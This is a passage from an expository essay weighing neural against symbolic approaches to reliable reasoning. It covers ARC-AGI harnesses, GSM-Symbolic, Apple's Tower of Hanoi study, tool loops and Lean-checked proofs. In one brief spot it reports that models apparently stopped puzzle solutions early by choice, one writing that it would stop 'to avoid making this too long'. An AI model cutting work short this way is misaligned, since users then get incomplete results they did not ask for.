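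Liu and colleagues made three changes. They fed in coordinates as ordinary numbers, added noise during training so that small errors would not build up, and limited how far back the network could look. With the first two changes and a long view of the past, the network fitted an ellipse to the whole track and extended it, as Kepler might have. With a short view, it calculated forces as Newton did. The equation of motion, written for small time steps, explains why a short view is enough:

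r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) − GM · r(t) / |r(t)|³ · (Δt)²

Here r is the planet's position relative to the sun, G is the gravitational constant and M is the sun's mass. The next position depends only on the last two positions and gravity, so older positions add no information.

The repair needed no symbols, which supports Bengio's view that a little built-in structure helps a lot. But it needed people who knew which law they were looking for. The first network's accurate predictions alone had not revealed that anything was missing.

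### Models of 2026

In 2023, language models trained only on text, with up to 175 billion parameters, failed completely at keeping track of objects moved between boxes. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models* (2026) reports that models with under a billion parameters can track entities, and that they outperform people at tracking them in naturalistic stories.

Long chains of events remain harder. A survey, *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), finds that models operating a computer identify a single next state fairly reliably but are much worse at planning a whole procedure. In a test involving physical surroundings, leading models were close to chance at reasoning forward over several steps, while people were very accurate. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) explains that long simulations can go wrong when two different real situations end up with similar internal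 representations. From then on, the simulation departs from reality without any visible error. A network with that fault would fail Vafa and colleagues' different-state test.

*World Agent* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, September 2026) tested eight models on keeping a simulated world running, which meant carrying the consequences of each event into later ones. Scores fell steadily as the researchers removed ready-made structure from the world, and all eight models did worst at checking what caused what. This supports the weaker form of Marcus's claim, that explicit structure helps, but it can't show that someone has to write the structure by hand.

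### Programs that models write

A language model can also write the explicit world model itself. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, consists of unfamiliar games with no stated rules or goals. The player sees a 64 × 64 grid of coloured cells and a list of permitted actions. Schema, a harness described by Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, makes a language model proceed like a physicist:

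1. It proposes which patches of colour are objects and which of their properties matter.
2. It writes a program that predicts how each action changes them.
3. It runs the program against everything observed so far and corrects any mismatch.
4. It uses the program to plan the next actions.

On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.33% without Schema and 95.35% with it, and a pair of Claude models reached about 99%. The weights were the same, so the gain came from the process around them. Zeng and colleagues used a stronger model or setting to rerun any game that scored below 80 and kept the better result. This explains part of the gain, but the difference is still very large. The games also suit the method unusually well because they follow exact rules and a wrong prediction shows up at once, but neither would be true when simulating a hospital.

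GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, wrote something similar without being required to. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model recorded each game's mechanics as logical rules in its own shorthand, and used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called this "*extraordinarily* vindicating", but said the key unknown was how robust the ability is.

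ARC Prize tested the model in two harnesses, and the results complicate the vindication. In one, the model could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep, and it scored 62.7% at a cost of about $26,000. In the other, it also kept its internal reasoning between turns, in a form that outsiders can't read, and it scored 99.9% for about $19,000. The readable notes evidently held only part of its world model. The hidden reasoning may well contain more shorthand of the same kind, but nobody outside OpenAI can check. As with other reasoning in written steps, no separate program makes the model follow the rules in its notes, whereas Python runs the rules in Schema.

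### AlexNot

AlexNot, a 2026 program, builds explicit models without a neural network. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, tested it on ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles that each show two to six pairs of coloured grids, before and after a change. The solver has to infer the rule behind the change and apply it to a new grid, and no two puzzles share a rule. AlexNot searches by evolution, repeatedly varying candidate programs and keeping those that best compress the examples, meaning short programs that make few errors. The preference for short programs would also settle the copying task with binary numbers, because "copy everything" is the shorter of the two rules.

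AlexNot solved 13.33% of the public puzzles, using 30 seconds of processor time and costing $0.000035 per puzzle. Case and Danger compare this with the leaders of the 2025 competition, which ARC Prize lists at 24.0%, 16.5% and 12.6% for $0.20 per puzzle, more than 5,000 times as much. The comparison is loose because those systems were tested on a different, private set of puzzles. Combining AlexNot with the 2025 winner, a neural system, gave 31.53% on the competition leaderboard, so the two evidently solve somewhat different puzzles.

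Accuracy has since risen far beyond that. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes agents built on an open language model that write and test programs for each puzzle. They scored 87.22% with four graphics processors and twelve hours of computing. AlexNot gets through the competition's 240 puzzles in under five minutes. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best entry of 2026 reached 91.25%. Explicit programs have done very well on this benchmark, but a large neural network proposes the most successful ones. Both Marcus and Sutton could find support in that. Case and Danger themselves say that the field should not go back to purely symbolic AI.

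AlexNot also shows how much depends on who chooses the vocabulary. Its search relies on pattern-matchers that its designers wrote for basic concepts. ARC-AGI's designers restricted the hidden rules to concepts of this kind, such as movement, counting and sameness, so that the puzzles would be fair to everyone. AlexNot's vocabulary therefore fits the test in advance. A story about a debt or a lie would need concepts that nobody has supplied, and searching for short programs would not help without them. Schema lets the language model choose the vocabulary, which makes the system more flexible but leaves the first and perhaps most important step to a neural network. The obvious human categories are also not always the ones that make a problem simple, as the "mine" and "yours" of Othello show.

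### Models without words

Yann LeCun would let the network learn its own vocabulary and never put it into words. His position differs from both of the others. He thinks that text contains too little about the physical world for a language model to learn how it works, and he also rejects hand-written symbols. His 2022 proposal, the joint-embedding predictive architecture, learns mainly from video. One network, the encoder E, turns what the camera sees into a vector, and another, the predictor P, estimates the vector for the next moment, given an action a. Training reduces the error

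‖P(E(xₜ), a) − E(xₜ₊₁)‖²

where xₜ is the scene at time t. Since the system compares vectors rather than pictures, it need not predict every leaf on a tree. To plan, it tries out sequences of actions in the predictor and picks the one that ends nearest to the goal. The training needs a safeguard, because an encoder that gave every scene the same vector would make the error zero and learn nothing.

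Google DeepMind's Genie models generate the pictures themselves. The first, in 2024, learned from videos of platform games without any record of which buttons the players had pressed. Genie 3, in August 2025, turned a text description into a scene that a user could move through in real time, and kept the scene consistent for a few minutes. A video game can keep a mug on a table indefinitely because its program stores the mug's position, but Genie doesn't store it, so the mug stays only as long as the network keeps drawing it.

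In 2020 Marcus doubted that richer input would make up for the lack of an explicit model, noting that blind children develop rich models of the world without sight. That is a good argument against the need for video, but not against learned models in general, since nobody wrote the models in the children's brains. The harder problem for LeCun's approach is checking what the model has learned. A vector has no entry labelled "mug", and a probe can find only what researchers think to look for. The same-state test at least needs no labels. A researcher could walk to the same corner of a generated city by two routes and see whether the same buildings are there.

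## What failures on puzzles and reworded problems show

The experiments that critics cite most often for premise 3 look only at a model's answers. Researchers reword or lengthen a problem that the model can solve. A system that had learned the underlying rule should still succeed, just as f(x) = x works for any number. When a model fails, critics conclude that it had only learned to imitate examples. But a system that has learned the right rule can also make mistakes in applying it, and the two kinds of failure need different remedies.

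### New names and numbers

GSM8K is a popular set of more than 8,000 grade-school arithmetic problems. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 of its questions into templates with placeholders for names and numbers. They filled in each template 50 times to make 50 test sets of 100 questions each, then tried these on 25 models.

The steps needed to solve a question are the same in every set, yet scores varied between sets. Gemma2-9B, a small open model, scored more than 12 points higher on its best set than on its worst, and the gap for Phi-3.5-mini was about 15 points. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. For 21 of the 25 models, the score on the original questions was above the middle of the range, perhaps because some of those questions had leaked into the training data.

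In an interview with Leah Hoffmann, *‘Not on the Best Path’*, Marcus said that this work was "basically showing the same thing" as the copying experiment. The parallel is loose, because the copying network got every odd number wrong, while most of these models lost some points and GPT-4o lost almost none.

The variation between sets is also weaker evidence than it looks, because chance alone could produce gaps of 12 to 15 points. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of answering each question correctly, independently of the others. The standard deviation of its score on 100 questions is then √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100), or 4 percentage points, and its best and worst scores on 50 such sets would typically differ by about 18 points.

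Chance does not so easily explain why the original questions were easier. The new numbers probably didn't make the arithmetic harder, because Mirzadeh and colleagues chose ranges close to the original ones and checked that the models could still do the sums. Leaked questions remain a plausible explanation, at least for the smaller models. If questions did leak, the original scores overstated what those models could do.

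### Extra words and unfamiliar words

The same researchers also lengthened questions by adding conditions. In one question, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so an hour-long call costs $31. A harder version lowers the price to $0.30 a minute after 25 minutes, which brings the total to $24. The hardest version adds a 25% discount on bills over $10, which brings it to $18. Each added condition reduced accuracy by more than the one before. This is bad for reliability, but people also do worse on harder problems.

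Their other change is more informative, because it adds no steps to the solution. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". Small kiwis still count, so he has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. Irrelevant remarks like this hurt Phi-3-mini most, lowering its score by more than 65%, and even o1-preview, one of the stronger models tested, did significantly worse. Showing the models eight solved versions of the same question without the irrelevant remark generally did not help.

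The mistake of subtracting five kiwis is good evidence that the models of 2024 often turned phrases into operations because similar phrases had called for those operations before. School problems rarely include useless facts, so a reader may assume that every fact matters, but even then no sensible reading of the story justifies the subtraction.

Later models are much harder to mislead. SimpleBench has over 200 multiple-choice questions, some of them trick questions, and nine people averaged 83.7% on it. The SimpleBench team used to state on its website that people outperformed every model tested, including Claude Fable at 81.9%, but has since crossed out that claim. The questions differ from the kiwi problem, so the comparison shows only a general improvement.

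PlanBench, a set of planning problems from Karthik Valmeekam, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues, tests dependence on wording in another way. Some of its problems describe a familiar task, such as stacking blocks, but replace the usual words with unrelated ones. The actions still have the same preconditions and effects, so a symbolic planner would find the same plan. A language model that relies mainly on training text about blocks would lose most of the benefit of that text.

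Reasoning models write out long chains of steps before answering. Apple researchers who later ran their own puzzles reported that these models improved considerably on such tests. Marcus credits Kambhampati with perhaps the first demonstration that one of them, o1, still broke down on harder problems. Disguising a problem fairly tests whether a model can follow stated rules, though it also removes knowledge that people would use.

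### Apple's puzzles

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested how models perform as a puzzle grows while its rules stay the same. Their best-known puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, using a third as a spare. Only one disc may move at a time, and a larger disc may never sit on a smaller one. The other puzzles involved swapping rows of checkers, taking people across a river and rearranging blocks. The models had to list every move, and a simulator checked the list.

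Reasoning models did better than ordinary ones on medium-sized puzzles, but both scored close to zero once the puzzles got large enough. On the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight discs. As they neared that point, they also wrote less reasoning, although they had plenty of room for more. Putting a correct algorithm in the prompt made no real difference.

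The paper spread very quickly, as did a reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025). One of Lawsen's objections was that the models ran out of space. At about ten tokens per move, a list of moves for 12 discs takes 40,950 tokens and one for 13 takes 81,910, more than the 64,000 the models were allowed. But a list for eight discs takes only 2,550. Lawsen concedes that the collapse came well before the limit, and suggests that the models chose to stop early. In someone else's replication, one model wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long".

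Apple's team replied in a revised version of the paper. With eight discs, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 of 255, so the models made mistakes long before they could have run out of space. The team also dropped puzzles with more than 12 discs.

Lawsen was right about the river-crossing puzzle. In it, actors and their agents have to cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is present. With six or more pairs and a boat for three, no solution exists, yet the original paper counted every answer as a failure. The revised analysis leaves those cases out and still finds that models mostly failed with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves to solve.

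Marcus mostly answered the reply by attacking its origins. In *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, he calls it an "error-ridden joke". Claude Opus did write most of it, and Lawsen corrected a mistake in the token calculation. But some of the river-crossing puzzles really were impossible, whoever pointed it out. Apple's own reply, which counts where the first errors fell, answers the objection about the output limit much better.

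### How errors add up

The length of a Hanoi solution follows from its structure. To move n discs, one moves the top n − 1 to the spare peg, moves the largest disc, and then moves the other n − 1 on top of it. If M(n) is the number of moves, then

M(n) = 2M(n − 1) + 1, so M(n) = 2ⁿ − 1

The Tower of Hanoi with n discs takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 1,023 for ten discs. If a model gets each move right with probability p, independently of the others, it completes the shortest solution without error with probability p raised to the power 2ⁿ − 1. With p = 0.999, that is about 36% for ten discs.

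| Discs | Moves | 99% right per move | 99.9% right | 99.99% right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% | 90% |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | effectively 0% | effectively 0% | effectively 0% |

A model that gets 99% of moves right would solve the five-disc Tower of Hanoi about three times in four, and the eight-disc version about one time in thirteen. Its accuracy on each move is the same in both, even though a graph of complete solutions would seem to show a sudden loss of ability. A collapse in complete solutions therefore doesn't show that a model lacks the rule.

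However, a constant error rate doesn't fully explain Apple's results. If the first mistake with eight discs comes around move 40, the error rate is roughly one move in 40. At that rate, a model would solve five discs less than half the time, yet Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect on five. It also made its first mistake before move 50 with 12 discs, but got past move 100 with ten. So the models became less accurate on individual moves as the puzzles grew, even where the moves were no harder. Random choice between possible tokens wasn't the cause either, since DeepSeek-R1 collapsed slightly earlier when the researchers made it always take the most likely token.

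### Knowing the method and carrying it out

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Give Me a Reason(ing Model)*, objects that a model that slips when asked to write out every step may still be able to reason. Lawsen's small trial supports this, because models that could not list the moves for large towers could write a short program that prints them. Supplying the algorithm did not help the models, which also suggests that finding the method was not their problem.

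Someone who can explain the method but loses their place at move 40 understands the puzzle in an ordinary sense, but is bad at carrying out the method. Premise 3 is about whether networks *dependably* apply rules, so failures of execution are evidence for it, though they don't show that the network lacks the rule.

Marcus, in *A knockout blow for LLMs?*, admits that many people also fail with eight discs, and calls this the weakness in the Apple paper's argument. He replies that people invented computers precisely because they make such mistakes, and that a general AI should combine human adaptability with a machine's reliability. People also fail because their memory is limited, which shouldn't be a problem for a machine with gigabytes of it. This is a good reason to demand better execution from machines. But Marcus gives up part of the original charge, because if failing with eight discs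 showed that a system didn't understand the puzzle, it would show the same about people.

The river puzzle is better evidence for Marcus. Claude could make about 100 correct Hanoi moves, but it went wrong after about four in the river puzzle. Accumulated slips can't explain a failure that early. Lawsen points out that every Hanoi move follows from a fixed procedure, while other puzzles require the solver to search among alternatives. Shojaee and colleagues answer that an 11-move crossing has far fewer possibilities to search than a 255-move tower. They think larger river puzzles may be rare on the web, and therefore rare in the training data. This would fit Marcus's long-standing claim that networks do well near their training data and badly further away, though nobody outside the companies can check that data.

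### A million moves without a mistake

Later in 2025, a system built on a language model solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 discs, making all 1,048,575 moves correctly. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used GPT-4.1-mini, a small and inexpensive model without special training in reasoning. They gave it no tools. Instead, they changed how they used it:

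1. Each call to the model asks for a single move. The prompt contains the general strategy, the current position of the discs and the previous move, and the model returns the next move and the resulting position.
2. The program discards any answer that is too long or wrongly formatted, since these are often signs of confusion.
3. It keeps asking until one answer is three votes ahead of every other, then passes the new position to the next call.

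Voting works so well because errors have to coincide to do any harm. If the model is right with probability p and all its errors go to one rival answer, the chance that the right answer gets k votes ahead first is

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

With p = 0.999 and k = 3, the vote goes wrong about once in a billion steps. A million-step run then has about a 99.9% chance of success, compared with effectively none if the model answers once per step.

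The calculation assumes that errors are independent, but two copies of one network often make the same mistake. In two runs over 10,000 randomly chosen steps, no step was wrong both times. In the full run, however, shared mistakes were more common than expected by chance when the program accepted long or badly formatted answers, and one step took 18 rounds of voting. Discarding those answers helped mainly because it removed shared mistakes.

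This suggests that the errors were occasional slips, which voting can correct only if the right answer is the most likely one. Voting would not help the copying network of 1998, which had never learned to output a final 1 and so would get every odd number wrong. GPT-4.1-mini evidently could apply the Hanoi rule to positions of any size, and its error rate per move barely changed as the researchers added discs. It differed in this respect from the models Apple tested, which had to produce the whole list of moves in one go. This difference suggests that much of their trouble came from keeping track of the discs over a long text, a weakness that Tang and colleagues also found in their experiments with boxes.

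Both sides can claim some support from the million-step run. It contradicts Marcus's claim that nobody can build something robust from such unreliable components, and no solver or planner chose the moves. But an ordinary program split up the task, stored the position, counted the votes and rejected bad answers. Meyerson and colleagues also deliberately decided what counted as a step and supplied the strategy, to test execution separately from insight. Their result shows that structure around a network can make it reliable at a task with known steps. It doesn't show whether the network could have worked out the steps itself, or how to count votes when no two answers match exactly.

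### Robots that move blocks

In *The Price Is Not Right*, Duggan, Lorang and colleagues (2026) had a simulated robot arm play the Tower of Hanoi with blocks instead of discs and marked areas instead of pegs. They compared a hybrid with π0, a vision-language-action model, which is a neural network that turns camera images and an instruction into robot movements. One version of π0 received only the command "Play Towers of Hanoi". The other received the correct next step each time from an external planner.

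| Task | π0 alone | π0 with correct plans | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move one block | 87% | 59.6% | 99% |
| Solve three blocks | 34% | 0% | 95% |
| Solve four blocks | 0% | 0% | 78% |

In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, Marcus says that this "very much vindicates" Apple's paper. But the success rates for single moves suggest that most of the gap in the three-block result comes from how well each system picks up and places blocks. Three blocks take seven moves. A robot that succeeds at 87% of moves would complete all seven about 38% of the time, and one that succeeds at 99% would do so about 93% of the time, close to the actual 34% and 95%. Duggan and colleagues also attribute the failures mainly to poor execution rather than a wrong sequence of moves. π0 never finished a game even when given correct plans, which should have helped if planning had been the main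 problem.

The four-block test is better evidence of failed generalisation. A robot with an 87% success rate per move would complete the 15 moves about 12% of the time, but neither version of π0 succeeded once. Both seemed to repeat the three-block routine, taking the first block to the right-hand area instead of the middle. The version without a planner had not been trained on four-block games, so its failure is unsurprising, but the version with a planner failed even though it was given correct instructions in words used in its training.

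The hybrid had advantages over π0. It came with a classical planning program, a separately trained object detector and a division of each skill into smaller steps. People had labelled the steps in its demonstrations, and the data recorded which steps could follow which. At test time, the user gave it the starting position and the goal in a form the planner could use.

The hybrid, however, learned from only 50 demonstrations of stacking and never saw a whole game, while π0 learned from 300 longer episodes, half of them complete games. The hybrid used a logic solver to infer the puzzle's rules from its demonstrations, rather than being given them. Training it also took about an eightieth of the energy. The study is good evidence that built-in structure saves data and effort when a task suits it. Marcus himself calls the hybrid "purpose-built" and would prefer a general system that works out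 what each situation needs.

Hybrids of this kind also work on less tidy tasks. *Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents* (2026) reports success rates of about 90% to 99.5% in two simulated household environments. A network that handles images and text picks out the few relevant facts, and a symbolic planner then searches for a plan. A small model with the planner was more reliable than a much larger model that did the whole task without one.

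But a robot can also learn to solve four-disc Hanoi without being given a finished plan. *Vector-Quantized World Model* (2026) describes a system that did so on a real arm by combining moves it had observed into a complete solution, using a world model learned from recordings of the robot's own play. Vector quantisation replaces each internal vector with the nearest entry in a fixed list of learned codes, so the system arguably acquired something like symbols too. Even so, the result shows that π0's failure with four blocks is not a general limit on learned robot control.

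### Easy questions, asked again

Puzzles with thousands of moves are unusual, and most users care more about whether a model gets a simple request right every time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving 18 models, without tools, 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four closely related versions.

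The five best of the 18 models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% under a stricter score that requires consistent success across repeated tries and related versions of a question. GPT-6.2 Astra did best under the stricter score, at 92.4%, according to Faisal (2026) in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*. For the weakest model, the share of questions it got right at least once was 80 points higher than the share it got right consistently.

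For comparison, four independent answers, each with a 97% chance of being right, would all be right about 89% of the time. Much of the drop among the leading models may therefore come from occasional errors adding up, as in the Tower of Hanoi, rather than from particular versions they cannot solve.

The researchers built each family of questions from one that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong at least once in four tries, so the exam's error rates are probably higher than those for everyday easy questions. They are still too high for an unattended system that has to be right every time.

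Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and letting the models reason for longer helped much less with pictures than with text and symbols. These errors count against the reliability of neural networks, but they give little support to the idea that networks fail because they lack rules over variables. An exact counting program would not help a model that can't tell which mugs are steaming, and the hybrids for robots and households also use neural networks to see.

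## Whether giving a model tools is enough

Opponents of Marcus's stronger claims think it is enough for a network to interpret the problem and for ordinary software to do the part that has to be exact. For instance, the network could pick out the steaming mugs and the software could count them. People disagree about whether such a system is neurosymbolic. Either way, its reliability depends largely on how often the network gives the software the right problem.

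### The tool loop

A model that uses tools works in a loop. It translates a problem, or part of one, into code or logical formulas. Software executes exactly what the model wrote, and the model then reads the result and either answers or decides what to do next.

Pan, Albalak and colleagues (2023), in *Logic-LM*, built an early version of this loop for logic puzzles. In one of their examples, Karen binge-watches every popular Netflix show and downloads a Netflix show if and only if she binge-watches it. *Black Mirror* is a Netflix show that Karen does not download. The question is whether it is popular.

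1. GPT-4 translates each sentence into logic. The first becomes "for all x, if x is a Netflix show and x is popular, then Karen binge-watches x".
2. A theorem prover applies the rules. If *Black Mirror* were popular, Karen would binge-watch it and therefore download it, which she doesn't, so the prover returns "false".
3. An interpreter, either a few fixed rules or a language model, matches that result to one of the multiple-choice answers.

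If a formula breaks the grammar of the logic, the prover stops, and Logic-LM can send the prover's error message to GPT-4 for another try.

With a code interpreter, the model writes the steps of the calculation as code, and Python runs it. For the problem about Oliver's kiwis, the model would write 44 + 58 + 2 × 44, Python would return 190, and the model would put that number into a sentence. Tools can also look up facts. Belle and Marcus give the example of the distance between Chicago and Tokyo, which ChatGPT might get wrong from memory. An extension turned such questions into queries to Wolfram Alpha, a program that computes answers from stored data.

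### Where errors remain

Running code exactly doesn't correct a mistake in translating the problem into code. A model that misread the kiwi problem as o1-mini did would write 44 + 58 + 88 − 5, and Python would return 185 without an error.

Pan and colleagues measured how often translation goes wrong. The table gives their results for GPT-4 before any corrections. When a translation would not run, Logic-LM used GPT-4's written reasoning instead.

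| Test | GPT-4 reasoning in writing | Logic-LM | Translations that ran | Correct answers among those that ran |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PrOntoQA (artificial, five steps) | 98.8% | 83.2% | 100% | 83.2% |
| ProofWriter (artificial, up to five steps) | 68.1% | 79.7% | 99.0% | 79.6% |
| LogicalDeduction (putting objects in order) | 75.3% | 87.6% | 100% | 87.6% |
| FOLIO (written by experts) | 70.6% | 78.9% | 79.9% | 80.4% |
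| AR-LSAT (law school admission test) | 35.1% | 43.0% | 32.6% | 60.0% |

The solver helped on four of the five tests. On PrOntoQA, however, about one answer in six was wrong even though every translation ran. Since the solver applies its rules exactly, the errors almost certainly came from GPT-4's translations. On the law school questions, two thirds of the translations didn't run.

Feedback from error messages helped more of the law school translations run, raising the share to 39.8%, but accuracy among those fell to 58.8%. Pan and colleagues explain that such feedback can make a formula valid without making it represent the problem correctly. In one failure, GPT-4 confused "below" with "above" and wrote Dan > Eve. The formula was grammatical, so the solver had no error to report.

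The model can also misread a correct result. For a puzzle about the ages of vehicles, a solver might return "convertible: 1, tractor: 2, minivan: 3". The convertible is the oldest only if 1 stands for the oldest, and the solver's output doesn't include that information.

Logic-LM's scores don't include errors in choosing a tool, because Pan and colleagues decided in advance which solver each test would use. Chiatti and colleagues write that when a model has many tools, choosing among them and combining results from several calls are both often brittle. An early wrong choice can spoil later steps, and they expect the difficulty to grow with the number and variety of tools.

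These figures are from 2023, and models translate far better now. Xena's *FLT* (2026) reports that in September 2026 an internal Anthropic model translated a complete proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. But errors can still enter in the same places.

### When a call is worth making

Suppose a model gets each step of its own reasoning right 99% of the time, while a tool never makes a mistake but the model translates the problem correctly only 95% of the time. If errors are independent and nobody catches them, the chances of a correct final answer are:

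| Method | Calculation | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Twenty unaided steps | 0.99²⁰ | 82% |
| One tool call that replaces all twenty | 0.95 | 95% |
| Ten tool calls in a row | 0.95¹⁰ | 60% |

So tools can make a system less reliable, even when they work perfectly. If p is the chance of getting one unaided step right, t the chance of a correct call, and m the number of steps the call replaces, then the call is worth making when

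t > pᵐ

In the last row, each call replaces only two steps, so it is an improvement only if it succeeds more than 0.99², or about 98%, of the time.

Logic-LM's results fit this rule. On ProofWriter, its lead over written reasoning grew from 7.1% on questions that needed no inference to 39.4% on the deepest ones, because a solver handles five steps as exactly as one. On PrOntoQA, GPT-4 scored 98.8% over five steps without a solver, which implies that it got each step right about 99.8% of the time. Adding a solver could only lower accuracy there, because the translation it relied on was right 83% of the time.

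The calculation changes completely when software can recognise a correct answer, because the model can then keep trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability s, the chance that at least one of n independent attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − s)ⁿ

Even if s is only 5%, a hundred attempts give a 99.4% chance that at least one will succeed. With a checker, the right answer has to turn up only once, whereas the voting that solved the 20-disc Tower of Hanoi required it to be the most common answer. Mathematics is the best example, because a program can check a proof however it was found.

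### Proofs in Lean and proofs in prose

AlphaProof, which Google DeepMind announced in 2024, relies on this kind of check. According to Belle and Marcus, a language model feeds a search through formal proofs written in Lean. Chiatti and colleagues note that Lean guarantees the proofs are correct, and that AlphaProof can propose lemmas, or intermediate results, that can help with other problems. Together with AlphaGeometry 2, it reached the silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. People translated the problems into Lean by hand, so the result is little evidence that a model can do this translation, the hardest part of the tool loop.

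A year later, in 2025, language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard, solving five of the six problems. They wrote their proofs in ordinary prose, without Lean. This counts against the idea that a network needs a formal checker to find difficult proofs. But someone still had to check the proofs, and human graders did that.

Human graders can't keep up with mass-produced mathematics. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts on 6 October 2026, reporting progress on 372 mathematical problems, and withdrew three in less than 24 hours. About 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), by Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London. The three withdrawn manuscripts did not. OpenAI withdrew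 them because of a sign error, which Lean catches wherever it breaks a step in the argument. Three withdrawals among roughly 400 unchecked manuscripts is a very low rate, though it includes only mistakes found by mid-November.

However, Lean code does not guarantee that a paper's main theorem is true. Among 290 theorems with Lean code, Buzzard counts about 38 where the code doesn't state the main result. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, and Buzzard has the impression that it published before some of the translations into Lean were complete. If so, the model had the proofs in at least those papers before Lean had checked them.

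The problem of translation also returns in a new place. Lean checks that a proof establishes a formal statement, but it can't check that the statement means what the mathematician intended. Buzzard gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right at first glance:

for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ

In Lean, the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean still accepts it as well-formed and would reject only an attempted proof. A mistranslation that made the statement true and easy to prove would be more dangerous, because Lean would then accept the proof.

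An expert can spot the zero in a moment, but other statements are much harder to inspect. The classification of finite simple groups, which the company Axiom has proved in Lean, depends on about 5,600 lines of essential definitions, and Buzzard has not met anyone who claims to have checked those of the sporadic groups carefully. A written proof and its Lean version can also differ. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen showing that the Lean proof accompanying OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow does not correspond to the written one. In such a case, the Lean proof may establish the theorem but leave the written argument unchecked.

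### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed, was an unusually clean case for checking. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released the proof on 20 November 2026 as 17 million lines of Lean with no written paper. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it a day later by working through the same four questions that Buzzard had posed for any proof of this kind:

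- **Is the formal statement right?** Experts had already vetted it, because it was part of Mathlib, Lean's shared library.
- **Does the code compile?** Dozens of people compiled it and got the same result.
- **Does the code prove that statement?** Two independent tools compared the theorem in Alpöge's code with the one in Mathlib and found them identical.
- **Is the proof valid, or does it exploit a bug in the checker?** Lean has had such a bug. Several checkers written in different programming languages therefore examined the proof. Two of them come with their own formal proof, relative to set theory, that they cannot accept a false one.

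This is a guarantee in the strict sense, with its assumptions stated, and it doesn't depend on trusting the model that produced the proof. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) explains that Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, used Anthropic's own coding agent to run some of the checks. This doesn't weaken the guarantee, because the checkers are ordinary programs and their results don't depend on the agent's opinion. Rubinstein published the scripts so that anyone can run them again.

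Finding the proof took strategies that Lean doesn't supply, though it can fill in routine steps. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a statement in which Alpöge describes steering the work towards a combination of two ideas that had succeeded in a simpler setting. He says that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". For example, Claude proposed how long a certain chain of operations should be, and Alpöge expects that suggestion alone to astonish other mathematicians. Lean may still have helped the search a great deal by rejecting false starts.

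Anthropic gives a clearer order of events for a related result from August 2026. Claude first wrote up its findings as a paper. Two of the company's mathematicians then examined them while another employee produced a Lean version with Claude. In this case, at least, Lean confirmed a result the model had already reached.

### Two readings of the proof

Marcus credits much of the proof to Alpöge's guidance, Lean and Mathlib. In the same comment, Marcus calls the achievement "truly, genuinely amazing" but expects little of it to carry over to other fields. Hundreds if not thousands of people built Mathlib, which Marcus presumes is of little use in biology, business or robotics. Above all, Lean and Mathlib depend on formal verification, which Marcus considers straightforward in mathematics but difficult elsewhere. Marcus compares the proof to Deep Blue's 1997 victory over Garry Kasparov, an impressive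 use of brute force that led to little else.

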